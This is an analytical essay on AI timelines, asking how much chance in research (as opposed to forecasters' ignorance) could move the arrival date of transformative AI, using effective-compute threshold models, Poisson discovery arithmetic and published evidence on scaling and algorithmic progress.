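# How much chance in AI research could change the arrival date of transformative AI

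## What the question asks, and the argument for robust timelines

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters predict its arrival with timelines, which are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. Many timelines depend on the computing power that developers put into training AI systems, which has grown steadily for years, and on ideas for using that power better, which researchers find partly by luck. Some people conclude that luck in research can shift the date only a little, because developers keep getting more chips and money whether or not researchers find new ideas.

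Suppose someone could rerun AI research from today a thousand times. Every run starts with the same papers, models and people, and in each later year all the runs have the same funding, chips and number of researchers. They differ only in small accidents. In one run, a bug spoils an experiment that would have revealed a better training method. In another, the two people who would have discovered that method together never meet. Each run ends when transformative AI arrives, and the question is how far apart the thousand arrival dates would be. The timeline is robust to research luck if nearly all the dates fall within a year or two of one another, but not if they are spread over decades.

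The starting point matters because a rerun from 1950 could delay or prevent any discovery made since then. Arrival dates might then vary widely for reasons irrelevant to a forecast made today.

### The terms

"Transformative AI" is loosely defined, and forecasters often use a related milestone instead. An AI that could do every job better and more cheaply than a person would clearly qualify as transformative. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about roughly this milestone, which it called "high-level machine intelligence", and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked about the similar-sounding "full automation of labour". *Timelines to Transformative AI*, by Convergence Analysis, points out that the forecast for that milestone reached 50% more than sixty years later. So some of the disagreement between published timelines comes from wording and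 has nothing to do with chance in AI research.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days according to Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, Gwern uses

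loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days and loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Put in GPT-3's compute and the loss is about 1.73. Put in a thousand times more and it falls to about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly a tenth, which is a meagre return, but a regular one.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The usual example is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, a factor called its compute-equivalent gain. On that estimate, a result that would have needed 10²⁴ operations with older designs needs between 2 × 10²² and 10²³ with a Transformer.

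Effective compute combines the two inputs. It is training compute multiplied by all the compute-equivalent gains that researchers have accumulated since some base year. If developers use ten times more compute and their methods become three times more efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Because the factors multiply, it is easier to add them up in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ G

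Here E is effective compute, C is training compute and G is the accumulated gain. In the simplest kind of forecast, transformative AI arrives when E reaches some threshold. Each rerun has the same chips and money, so C follows much the same path, and luck in research changes the arrival date through G.

### Luck and ignorance

The spread of dates across reruns differs from the width of a forecaster's distribution, though people easily confuse the two. A bent coin illustrates the difference.

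Someone tosses a coin once a day, and a bell rings on the day of the 500th head. A forecaster knows only that the chance of heads is between a quarter and a half. The bell should ring around day 1,000 if the chance is a half and around day 2,000 if it is a quarter, so the forecast has to cover nearly three years. But if the game were rerun with the same coin, the bell would ring at almost the same time, with a standard deviation of 32 days if the chance of heads is a half and 77 days if it is a quarter.

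Nearly all of the forecaster's three years is parameter uncertainty: the coin has the same bend in every rerun, but the forecaster doesn't know what it is. Luck accounts for the 32 or 77 days, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the bend exactly. In AI forecasting, the bend corresponds to unknown quantities such as the average rate of algorithmic progress or the amount of effective compute that transformative AI needs. Even if every rerun would finish within the same eighteen months, a forecaster can be so unsure of these quantities that their timeline runs from 2028 to the next century.

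In a second game, the bell rings on the first head, and the coin is bent so that heads comes up one day in a thousand. The average wait is about 1,000 days, as it was with the fairest coin in the first game. But the standard deviation is also about 1,000 days, so even a forecaster who knows the coin perfectly can say almost nothing useful about the date. Much of the dispute about research luck is about which of these two games AI research resembles.

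*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to simulate something close to the rerun, for the special case in which AI systems do the AI research. In the model, each improvement arrives after a random wait and multiplies the quality of the software by some factor. Better software then shortens the average wait for the next improvement. If this feedback is strong enough, software quality becomes infinite at a finite date. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but the date still serves as a marker. The paper simulates 1,400 histories with identical parameters, and each one produces a different date.

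How much the wait varies depends on the size of the ideas. At the feedback strength they use for illustration, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 10% of the average wait if each idea improves the software by 5%, about 37% if each idea doubles the software's quality, and about 65% if each one multiplies it by ten. As the ideas grow larger, the figure approaches 100%, and the model turns into the game of the single head.

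The same paper also has a case of ignorance with no luck in it at all. Li and colleagues took a smooth version of the model, in which any given feedback strength produces exactly one date, and spread their belief over a range of possible strengths. Among the strengths that lead to a runaway, the median wait was 17 months, yet there was a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Compare a world in which the strength is known, at their central value, and ideas arrive at random, each one a doubling. Their formula then gives a chance of well under one in a thousand of waiting more than five years. In that comparison the long tail comes from ignorance. (Li and colleagues warn that their figures illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast anything. The range of feedback strengths is also just one choice among many.)

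Evidence can reduce a forecaster's ignorance without changing how much depends on luck. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) raised its probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Some of that revision may reflect a recent stretch of lucky research. But a forecaster can make a revision that large purely by learning more about the pace of progress, and that learning wouldn't change the spread of arrival dates across reruns from any given day.

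Drawing the line so firmly invites a philosophical objection. Statisticians call the two things aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge), and ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects definitions of them that contradict one another. The post cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the label is the modeller's choice and mainly indicates which uncertainties the modeller means to reduce. That seems right. The bug that spoiled an experiment was bad luck to the field, but anyone who had read the code could have known about it. Here, the modeller makes the choice by deciding what the reruns hold fixed. If the reruns held fixed every line of code and every conversation as well as the budgets, all thousand might finish on the same afternoon. If they hold fixed only the starting state, money,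 chips and number of researchers, as above, the distinction is clear enough to work with.

### Where the scaling view comes from

Two essays gave the view its present form. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) found the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs and did well for a while, then lost to general methods (search and learning) that could make use of more computation. A year later, after GPT-3, Gwern set out a strong and a weak form of the scaling hypothesis. The strong form holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. The weak form, which Gwern attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, holds that researchers must still find the right algorithms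 piece by piece, and that compute mostly helps them search. Gwern, once a sceptic, sided with the strong form, writing, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come."

Neither essay settles the question about luck. Sutton picked his cases in hindsight, and he argues that scalable methods win eventually without saying when. In his examples, success in Go came twenty years after success in chess. Gwern's strong form depends on a discovery, since somebody first has to find the design that scales. He thought this mattered less than it seems, because the older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, though they would have cost more, but this is an untested guess. He also thought the main shortage had been of people willing to bet millions of dollars on a large model. If so, much of the luck in AI's past was luck in funding, which the rerun excludes by design.

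### The argument in five premises

The case for robust timelines goes like this.

1. Capability depends mainly on effective compute.
2. Training compute supplies much of the growth in effective compute, and supplies it steadily.
3. Algorithmic gains are many and small, or else they follow from the growth of compute.
4. When one group misses a discovery, another group soon makes it.
5. No required discovery is outstanding, meaning an idea without which no available amount of compute would produce transformative AI.

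Therefore the thousand dates would lie close together.

Premise 1 reduces the question about dates to one about the sum of two terms. Under premise 2, one of those terms is nearly the same in every run. Premise 3 deals with the other by averaging, since a run that is unlucky with one small idea will probably be lucky with another, as with the 500 heads. Premise 4 covers the occasional large idea, whose effect does not average out, and premise 5 rules out the case in which the sum doesn't matter. The argument doesn't give the date itself, so someone can accept all of it and expect transformative AI in 2029 or in 2090.

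If premise 1 is false and capability does not depend mainly on effective compute, a thousand runs could have similar effective compute but produce systems with different capabilities. There is some reason to worry about this, since Gwern could calculate the loss of a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute but had no idea what it would have learned, and knew of nobody who did. Convergence Analysis found that many published timelines share the scaling assumption, so they may all be wrong if it is. Such an error would, in the first instance, show ignorance about what drives capability. It would show that luck matters only if the missing factor is something people have to stumble upon.

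If training compute stops growing (premise 2), the remaining progress has to come from ideas, and next year's chips no longer make up for an idea that nobody found. The same bad luck then causes a longer delay. Uneven growth in compute, because of a war or a collapse in funding, would also make the real arrival date vary more. But the reruns all share one path of spending and chips, so that variation is not research luck.

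Premise 3 is already a little shaky as a general claim, because ideas clearly differ a lot in size. Epoch AI contrasts the Transformer's gain of 10 to 50 times with multi-query attention, a later refinement that saves no training compute. Li and colleagues prove that in their model, for a given average wait, the date is most predictable when all ideas are equally large. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls sudden, broad improvements in algorithms rare, but says that nobody can rule them out and that the evidence is very thin. If a few big ideas supply most of the gain, the dates vary more between runs, unless those ideas depend on compute and so arrive at much the same time in every run.

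If progress comes from big ideas, the argument depends heavily on premise 4. When a missed discovery can stay missed for ten years, a run that misses a large one falls behind and stays behind. If the ideas were small, it would hardly matter if the premise were false. Having many research groups isn't enough to make the premise true, because groups that read the same papers and follow the same fashions can all overlook the same thing. In 2020 Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, the budgets and the people to build something like GPT-3, and had not done so because they did not believe in scaling.

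The failure of premise 5 would weaken the argument most. Until someone finds the missing idea, extra compute brings the date closer only by helping with the search, and the arrival date becomes a waiting time like that of the single head. Some papers start from this view. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists the discovery of fundamental new algorithms among the steps that must all succeed. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economics paper, treats the invention of transformative AI as a series of monthly trials that ends after n breakthroughs, where n is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report* says only that overcoming the limits of current systems could take many years if it requires a major conceptual breakthrough.

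The amount of luck this implies depends on n. If each breakthrough has the same small chance of arriving in any month, and they must come one after another, the standard deviation of the total wait is about 1/√n of its average. That is 100% for one missing idea, 50% for four and 20% for twenty-five. More missing ideas would put transformative AI further off but make its date easier to predict relative to the length of the wait. The date is hardest to predict when only one idea is missing, because a forecaster who knew everything else about the field could still be wrong by decades.

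## How far one discovery moves the date

A forecast based only on when effective compute reaches a threshold is crude, but it lets us estimate how many months a missed discovery would delay transformative AI.

For decades, forecasters have predicted when AI would arrive by estimating when computing would reach some threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec and others, who asked when computers would match the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability) for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to train a brain, and measured progress in effective compute. Her median date was 2050. The weakest part of all these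 forecasts is the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls "assumed rather than demonstrated".

The model's inputs are illustrative. Suppose effective compute has to grow by another 6 orders of magnitude. Training compute adds 0.65 orders a year (a factor of about 4.5), and better algorithms add 0.5 (a factor of about 3.2). The 6 is chosen for convenience, but the growth rates are near recent ones. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes an estimate that compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year and the efficiency of its use by a factor of 3.0.

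Write D for the distance and g for total yearly growth. Then

arrival time = D / g = 6 / 1.15 ≈ 5.2 years

If researchers never had another useful idea, compute alone would cover the distance in 6 / 0.65, or about 9.2 years. So if no discovery is strictly required, bad luck in research can delay transformative AI by at most four years. Much of the scaling view's appeal comes from this limit on the delay.

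### Losing an idea, or finding it late

Suppose one of the ideas behind the 5.2 years is worth a factor of ten, and in some rerun nobody ever finds it or anything like it. Other sources would have to supply the missing order of magnitude, which at 1.15 orders of magnitude a year takes 1 / 1.15 = 0.87 years, or about ten months.

By the same calculation, losing an idea that doubles efficiency would delay transformative AI by about three months. Losing the Transformer, which Epoch AI credits with a 10- to 50-fold efficiency gain, would delay it by 0.87 to 1.5 years. These delays are short, even though the losses are permanent, because everything else keeps growing so fast.

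An idea that comes late doesn't delay transformative AI, provided it arrives before the threshold. Say the tenfold idea should have come in year 1 and comes in year 4. For three years, effective compute is a tenth of what it would have been, and AI systems are worse for it. When someone finds the idea, effective compute jumps tenfold and returns to the path it would have followed. The arrival date stays the same because crossing the threshold depends on total effective compute at that time, regardless of the order in which the gains came.

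Finding the idea late delays transformative AI only if the idea turns up after year 5.2. If it turns up in year 5.5, transformative AI arrives in year 5.5. If it hasn't turned up by year 6.1, the run reaches the threshold without it, so the longest possible delay is 0.87 years.

Finding a better training method late has less lasting effect, because the method works on chips that developers already own. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software raises the efficiency of all existing compute, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. A late chip design therefore has a lasting effect, because companies have spent the intervening years buying worse chips.

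Late ideas do have a small lasting effect in *GATE*. It treats the largest training run as something that developers add to continuously, so the operations they spent before the idea arrived stay inefficient. But effective compute in the example grows about fourteenfold a year, so the most recent additions far outweigh the old ones. Under that accounting, a tenfold idea that arrives a year before the threshold delays the crossing by about nine days, no matter how overdue the idea is.

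A larger complication is the delay between finding an idea and being able to use it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that new algorithms may need work to run well on existing hardware and to fit existing infrastructure, and that some show little benefit in small experiments. The relevant date in the model is when the idea improves the largest training runs, so a discovery made in year 5 that takes a year to put into practice belongs in year 6.

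### Discoveries at random

Real reruns would differ in many discoveries at once, some early and some late. Events that arrive at random are usually modeled as a Poisson process, in which the chance of an event is the same in every short stretch of time, whatever has happened before. If discoveries come at an average rate of λ a year, the expected wait for the next one is 1/λ years, however long ago the last one came. Over t years the number of discoveries has an average of λt and a variance of λt. If the average is 16, for example, the actual number will typically fall between 12 and 20.

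Each discovery raises effective compute by j orders of magnitude, where j may vary between discoveries. The spread of arrival dates then follows in three steps.

1. Cut time into short slices. In a slice of length dt there is a chance λ·dt of a jump, so the slice adds a variance of about λE[j²]·dt, where E[j²] is the average of the squared jump size. The slices are independent and their variances add up, which gives λE[j²]·t after t years.
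2. A typical run reaches the threshold after about D/g years. By then the variance is λE[j²]·D/g, and its square root is the distance, in orders of magnitude, by which a typical run is ahead or behind.
3. A run that is one order behind needs about 1/g years to catch up. Dividing by g therefore turns orders of magnitude into years.

The result is

SD ≈ √(λE[j²] · D / g³)

where SD is the standard deviation of the arrival date, in years.

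Statisticians reached the same formula by studying first hitting times, the moments when random processes first meet a boundary. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, describe uses of the idea that include the lengths of hospital stays and strikes. In the strike example, the two sides' positions drift together at random until the gap closes. The standard model is the Wiener process, a path that drifts steadily while small shocks push it up and down. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025), a paper about patients' health, uses a hitting time whose average is distance divided by drift and whose "shape" is distance squared divided by the variance of the shocks. The variance of the hitting time is the average cubed divided by the shape. Substituting D for the distance, g for the drift and λE[j²]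 for the variance of the shocks gives λE[j²]·D/g³ again.

The match is only approximate, because a Wiener process can go down as well as up. That fits a patient's health better than AI research, where people seldom forget a good method. The difference matters much only when progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small ones, as the second example below shows.

The jump size is squared in the formula, so one big idea adds far more spread than many small ideas with the same total. The growth rate, g, is cubed because faster growth leaves less time for luck to accumulate and also shortens the time needed to repair each shortfall. Growing compute can therefore shrink the effect of research luck, even though compute growth itself involves no research luck.

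Doubling the distance to the threshold, D, to 12 doubles the wait to 10.4 years but multiplies the standard deviation of the arrival date by only 1.4. A forecaster who is badly wrong about where the threshold is can therefore still estimate fairly well how much the date depends on luck.

### Many small gains

Suppose researchers find ten improvements a year, averaging 0.05 orders of magnitude each. An average one cuts the compute needed by about 11%. Let the sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which most improvements are smaller than average and a few are several times larger. The average squared size is then 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so λE[j²] is 0.05, and

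SD ≈ √(0.05 × 6 / 1.15³) ≈ 0.44 years

or a little over five months. Of a thousand reruns, the middle 800 would finish between about 4.7 and 5.8 years from now. A typical run makes about 52 improvements on the way, and by then the good and bad luck have mostly cancelled. This is premise 3 working as its defenders intend. (If every improvement were exactly average in size, the standard deviation would fall further, to 0.31 years.)

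### A few large discoveries

Suppose instead that all algorithmic progress comes from discoveries worth a factor of 100, and that researchers make one every four years on average. The average yearly growth is still 0.5 orders of magnitude. But λE[j²] is 0.25 × 2² = 1, twenty times what it was, and the formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.0 years.

With so few discoveries, we can calculate the exact distribution by counting. Each discovery reduces the growth in compute still needed by two orders of magnitude.

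| Discoveries made | Orders left for compute | Year when compute has covered them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0 | already there |

In about 43 of a thousand reruns, researchers make three discoveries within the first 3.1 years, and the run crosses the threshold on the day of the third. In another 137, they have made exactly two by then, and the run crosses at 3.1 years. In about 275, the second discovery comes between 3.1 and 6.2 years, and the run crosses when it does. In the largest group, about 330, researchers have made only one discovery by year 6.2, and the run crosses at that point. In about 115, the first discovery comes after year 6.2, and the run crosses then. In the last hundred, researchers never make a discovery, and compute alone takes the run over the threshold at 9.2 years.

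So the middle 800 runs range from about 3.1 to 9.2 years, a spread of about six years, compared with thirteen months for the small gains. The average pace of research is the same in both cases.

The approximate formula closely matches the standard deviation found by exact counting, 1.95 years, but describes the shape of the distribution poorly. A bell curve with the formula's average and spread would put the middle 800 runs between 2.7 and 7.8 years, and so miss many of the late ones. The true average, 5.6 years, is also later than the formula's, because a discovery worth two orders of magnitude often takes a run well past the threshold, and the excess doesn't make the date any earlier.

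Even here, compute growth limits the delay. A tenth of the runs have no luck and still reach transformative AI at 9.2 years. A model without compute growth has no such limit. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes such a model, in which progress depends on accumulating insights that improve AI without using more resources.

Most real ideas seem to fall between these two cases. If all ideas have the same size and the yearly growth from algorithms stays at 0.5, the standard deviation grows with the square root of that size. It is 0.77 years if each idea doubles efficiency and 1.4 years if each multiplies it by ten. Epoch AI reports a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks from the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It also cites a rough estimate by Davidson and colleagues that single improvements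 to post-training (tuning a model after its main training) usually bring gains of 5 to 30 times. If ideas that big supplied all the algorithmic growth, the standard deviation would be between 1.2 and 1.7 years.

A mixture is more plausible. If half the growth comes from small gains like those above and half from tenfold ideas that arrive every four years on average, the standard deviation of the date is about one year, and the tenfold ideas account for 91% of the variance. The amount of luck in the date therefore depends mostly on how much of the growth comes from tenfold ideas, and a forecaster estimating it can nearly ignore the small improvements, however many there are.

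### A discovery that nothing can replace

In both examples, enough compute makes up for any missing idea. But if a discovery is required no matter how much compute is available, transformative AI arrives once both effective compute has crossed the threshold and somebody has made the discovery.

Let T be the time that scaling takes, here 5.2 years, and w the average wait for the discovery. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat T as fixed. The chance that nobody has made the discovery by time T is e^(−T/w). A Poisson process has no memory, so if the discovery is still missing at that point, the expected further wait is w, exactly as it was at the start. Multiplying the two gives

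expected delay = e^(−T/w) · w

If w is 3 years, the expected delay is about half a year. In 82% of runs, the discovery arrives while developers are still scaling up, so the requirement causes no delay. But in one run in ten, transformative AI takes more than 6.9 years to arrive.

When w is 9 years, the expected delay is about 5 years. In 56% of runs, scaling reaches the threshold before the discovery is made, and the discovery then takes another nine years on average. One in ten runs takes longer than 20.7 years in total. In this model an early discovery doesn't speed up the scaling, so no run finishes before 5.2 years and luck can only push the date back.

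The expected delay depends on the ratio of w to T. A discovery with an average wait of one year would delay the date by about two days, because almost all of the wait would overlap with scaling. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes the opposite extreme, in which the hardware and engineering are already more than good enough and one final "keystone" breakthrough makes AGI possible at once. In that case T is zero and the expected delay equals w.

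The date is therefore more predictable when the threshold is distant. If D were 12 and scaling took 10.4 years, the same nine-year discovery would delay the date by 2.8 years on average, because researchers would have twice as long to find it.

Nobody knows w. If 3 and 9 years seemed equally likely, the expected delay would be the average of the two results, about 2.8 years, but the combined distribution of dates may not match that of any single value of w. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* handles this uncertainty by letting the chance of each breakthrough follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over all values between 0 and 1. This is a sensible way to produce one overall forecast, but it combines chance with ignorance of the odds, and a reader who sees only the resulting timeline can't separate the two.

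### Luck compared with ignorance

The threshold model can measure the effects of luck and ignorance in the same unit. Without randomness, algorithms improve smoothly, and the forecaster is uncertain only about how fast. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the true pace is that algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, or 0.30 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. In the model, transformative AI arrives in 6.3 years at the slowest of these rates and 2.6 years at the fastest.

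That is an 80% range, like the ones above, and it is 3.7 years wide. It is more than three times as wide as the range luck produces with many small gains, but narrower than the six years rare hundredfold discoveries produce. So the familiar claim that ignorance matters more than luck holds in the model if progress comes from many small gains, but not if nearly all of it comes from a few enormous ones.

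When each idea brings only a small improvement, luck adds little to the uncertainty about the arrival date. The standard deviation from not knowing the rate of algorithmic progress is about 1.4 years, and the standard deviation from luck is 0.44 years. Independent sources of spread combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is only about 1.5 years.

Forecasters have made errors of this size. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. With all else as in the example, transformative AI arrives in 7.9 years at 30% a year and in 5.3 years at 200%. That difference of about two and a half years is roughly the delay from losing three tenfold ideas for good.

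Uncertainty about the distance to transformative AI probably matters more than uncertainty about the rate of progress. Each extra order of magnitude adds 0.87 years, so a forecaster who expects 6 orders when the truth is 12 will be wrong by more than five years. Averaging over small discoveries does not correct that error.

Luck and ignorance are also less separate than the arithmetic suggests, because forecasters estimate the pace of progress from past progress, which also depended on luck. Suppose a field's true rate is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and forecasters have perfect records for ten years. If progress comes from ten small gains a year on average, the measured rate will typically be between 0.43 and 0.57. If it comes from one hundredfold discovery every four years on average, the measured rate will typically be between 0.2 and 0.8. Where large ideas dominate, chance therefore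 widens the range of possible arrival dates and also makes the average rate harder to estimate.

### What the model leaves out

What researchers already know affects how fast they learn more. The analysis so far leaves this out by assuming that a discovery adds its gain and changes nothing else. *GATE* includes it through an equation in which the growth rate of software efficiency depends on the efficiency already reached. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, a run that has fallen behind still has easy ones left, so it tends to catch up. If ideas build on one another, it falls further behind. The threshold model includes neither effect, so it could overstate or understate how much luck changes the date.

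The feedback is stronger once AI systems do the research. In the model that Li and colleagues analyse, where each improvement speeds up the search for the next, a late idea is never free: if the first one comes a month late, everything after it also comes a month late. With ideas that each double the quality of the software, a first expected wait of 4.5 months and their central feedback strength, the average time to runaway growth is 19 months. Nine runs in ten fall between about 10 and 32 months. A forecaster who watched the process would not become more certain in relative terms, either. However far it had gone, the remaining time would have the same percentage spread. (This applies when all the parameters are known. Someone who was still learning them could improve.)

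Impressive discoveries also speed up progress by attracting investment that buys chips, an effect the reruns exclude. In the real world, an early breakthrough would therefore advance AI by more than its direct gain.

Discoveries also depend on one another, which a Poisson process ignores. One good idea often leads to several more. If the ten small gains a year arrived in batches of four, their standard deviation would rise from 0.44 to 0.70 years. But researchers who fail at one approach usually try another, and several groups may be close to the same result. Both effects make discoveries more regular than in a Poisson process, which reduces the spread.

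Finally, the model assumes that an idea's gain is the same at every scale, so a tenfold gain in a small experiment is also tenfold in the largest training run. *GATE* makes the same simplification and lists it among its limitations. If an idea's gain instead grows with compute, the unlucky run gets less from each tenfold increase in compute, so its delay keeps growing for as long as scaling continues rather than staying at a fixed number of months.

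## How closely capability has followed compute

Over the past decade as a whole, the evidence fits premises 1 and 2 fairly well. Capability has followed effective compute, and training compute has steadily supplied much of the growth. The evidence has fit them less well since 2024, when capability began to rise faster, and in 2025 capability kept rising although training compute barely grew.

### What a scaling law predicts

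Gwern's formula gives a model's error from training compute alone. A more common version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, splits compute into the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D here is the amount of training text. Researchers find A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting a curve. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer can work out how low the error will go on a given budget.

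The formula has no term for time, so using it to predict a date requires a forecast of how fast budgets will grow. It also doesn't specify what a model with a given error can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaling laws have predicted the gains from extra compute very well over limited ranges, but that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to relate error to usefulness. A typical score stays near zero while the tasks are too hard, then climbs steeply and flattens out near 100%. The error in predicting text may fall smoothly throughout, so someone watching a single benchmark can see no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

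A small change in error also corresponds to a large change in compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the Transformer cut the avoidable part of the error by only 4.6%, but that matching this improvement with older designs would have taken about seven times as much compute (95% interval 3 to 46). Slight mistakes in measuring error therefore cause large mistakes in estimates of compute-equivalent gain.

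### Two fairly steady trends

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Genewein and colleagues attribute this to chips that deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, and to budgets that have grown about 2.5-fold a year. So most of the growth has come from people's willingness to spend, which the reruns hold fixed.

Capability is harder to put on a scale, because new models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale by assigning each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324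 scores from 179 models.

Capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Neither trend is built into the capability calculation, which uses neither training compute nor release dates.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released thirteen months later, scores 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model.

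METR, an institute that tests AI systems, instead measures capability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

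Both measures have weaknesses. In March 2026, a correction to METR's method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that index values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

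The index also leans towards mathematics and reasoning and reduces many skills to one number. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on a benchmark that includes images. So two reruns with equal index scores could still produce quite different systems.

### The part that compute doesn't explain

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress across the field indirectly. They measure the growth in capability and training compute, subtract the capability gain that the extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest of the gain to algorithms.

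This accounting makes premise 1 hard to refute. If capability jumps in a year when training compute stays flat, the jump is counted as algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute by definition, so capability still follows effective compute. The premise is informative only if training compute and algorithmic progress each behave predictably when measured separately. Training compute largely does, since models built to the same recipe improve regularly with scale, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary greatly.

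For some time the standard estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, was that the compute a language model needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year. They compared the errors of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts. To these they fitted the scaling law above, modified so that a parameter or a word of training text counted for more each year by a constant percentage. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the gain is about 22,000-fold, while compute grew a millionfold. In a separate calculation comparing pairs of models, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling.

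Their method assumed a constant percentage, so it would have returned a smooth rate of progress even if all the progress had come in three jumps. They checked whether the rate differed before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, but they call the test underpowered. They also never saw a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000 times, between any two models in their data.

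Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found that these estimates can be biased because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But a laboratory with better algorithms may use less data because it is already ahead, which makes the estimate too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data use was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

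One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37 in the scaling law, whereas the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overstated the growth rate ninefold, and that the yearly gain is about 13% rather than threefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

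Ho, Denain and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring the return to compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a recipe and differ in scale. Using the average return, they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. On this estimate, about 0.3 of the 0.55 units of yearly progress would continue even if training compute stopped growing. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of family. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the researchers can't explain the difference.

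The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of capability levels, the researcher tracked the least training compute anyone had used to reach it. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and 60-fold a year in an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement.

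These figures measure how much compute followers need to catch up. Followers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the figures leave out the large model's compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. Such savings don't let anyone surpass the best existing model, so they matter less for the arrival date than one would think from the headline number.

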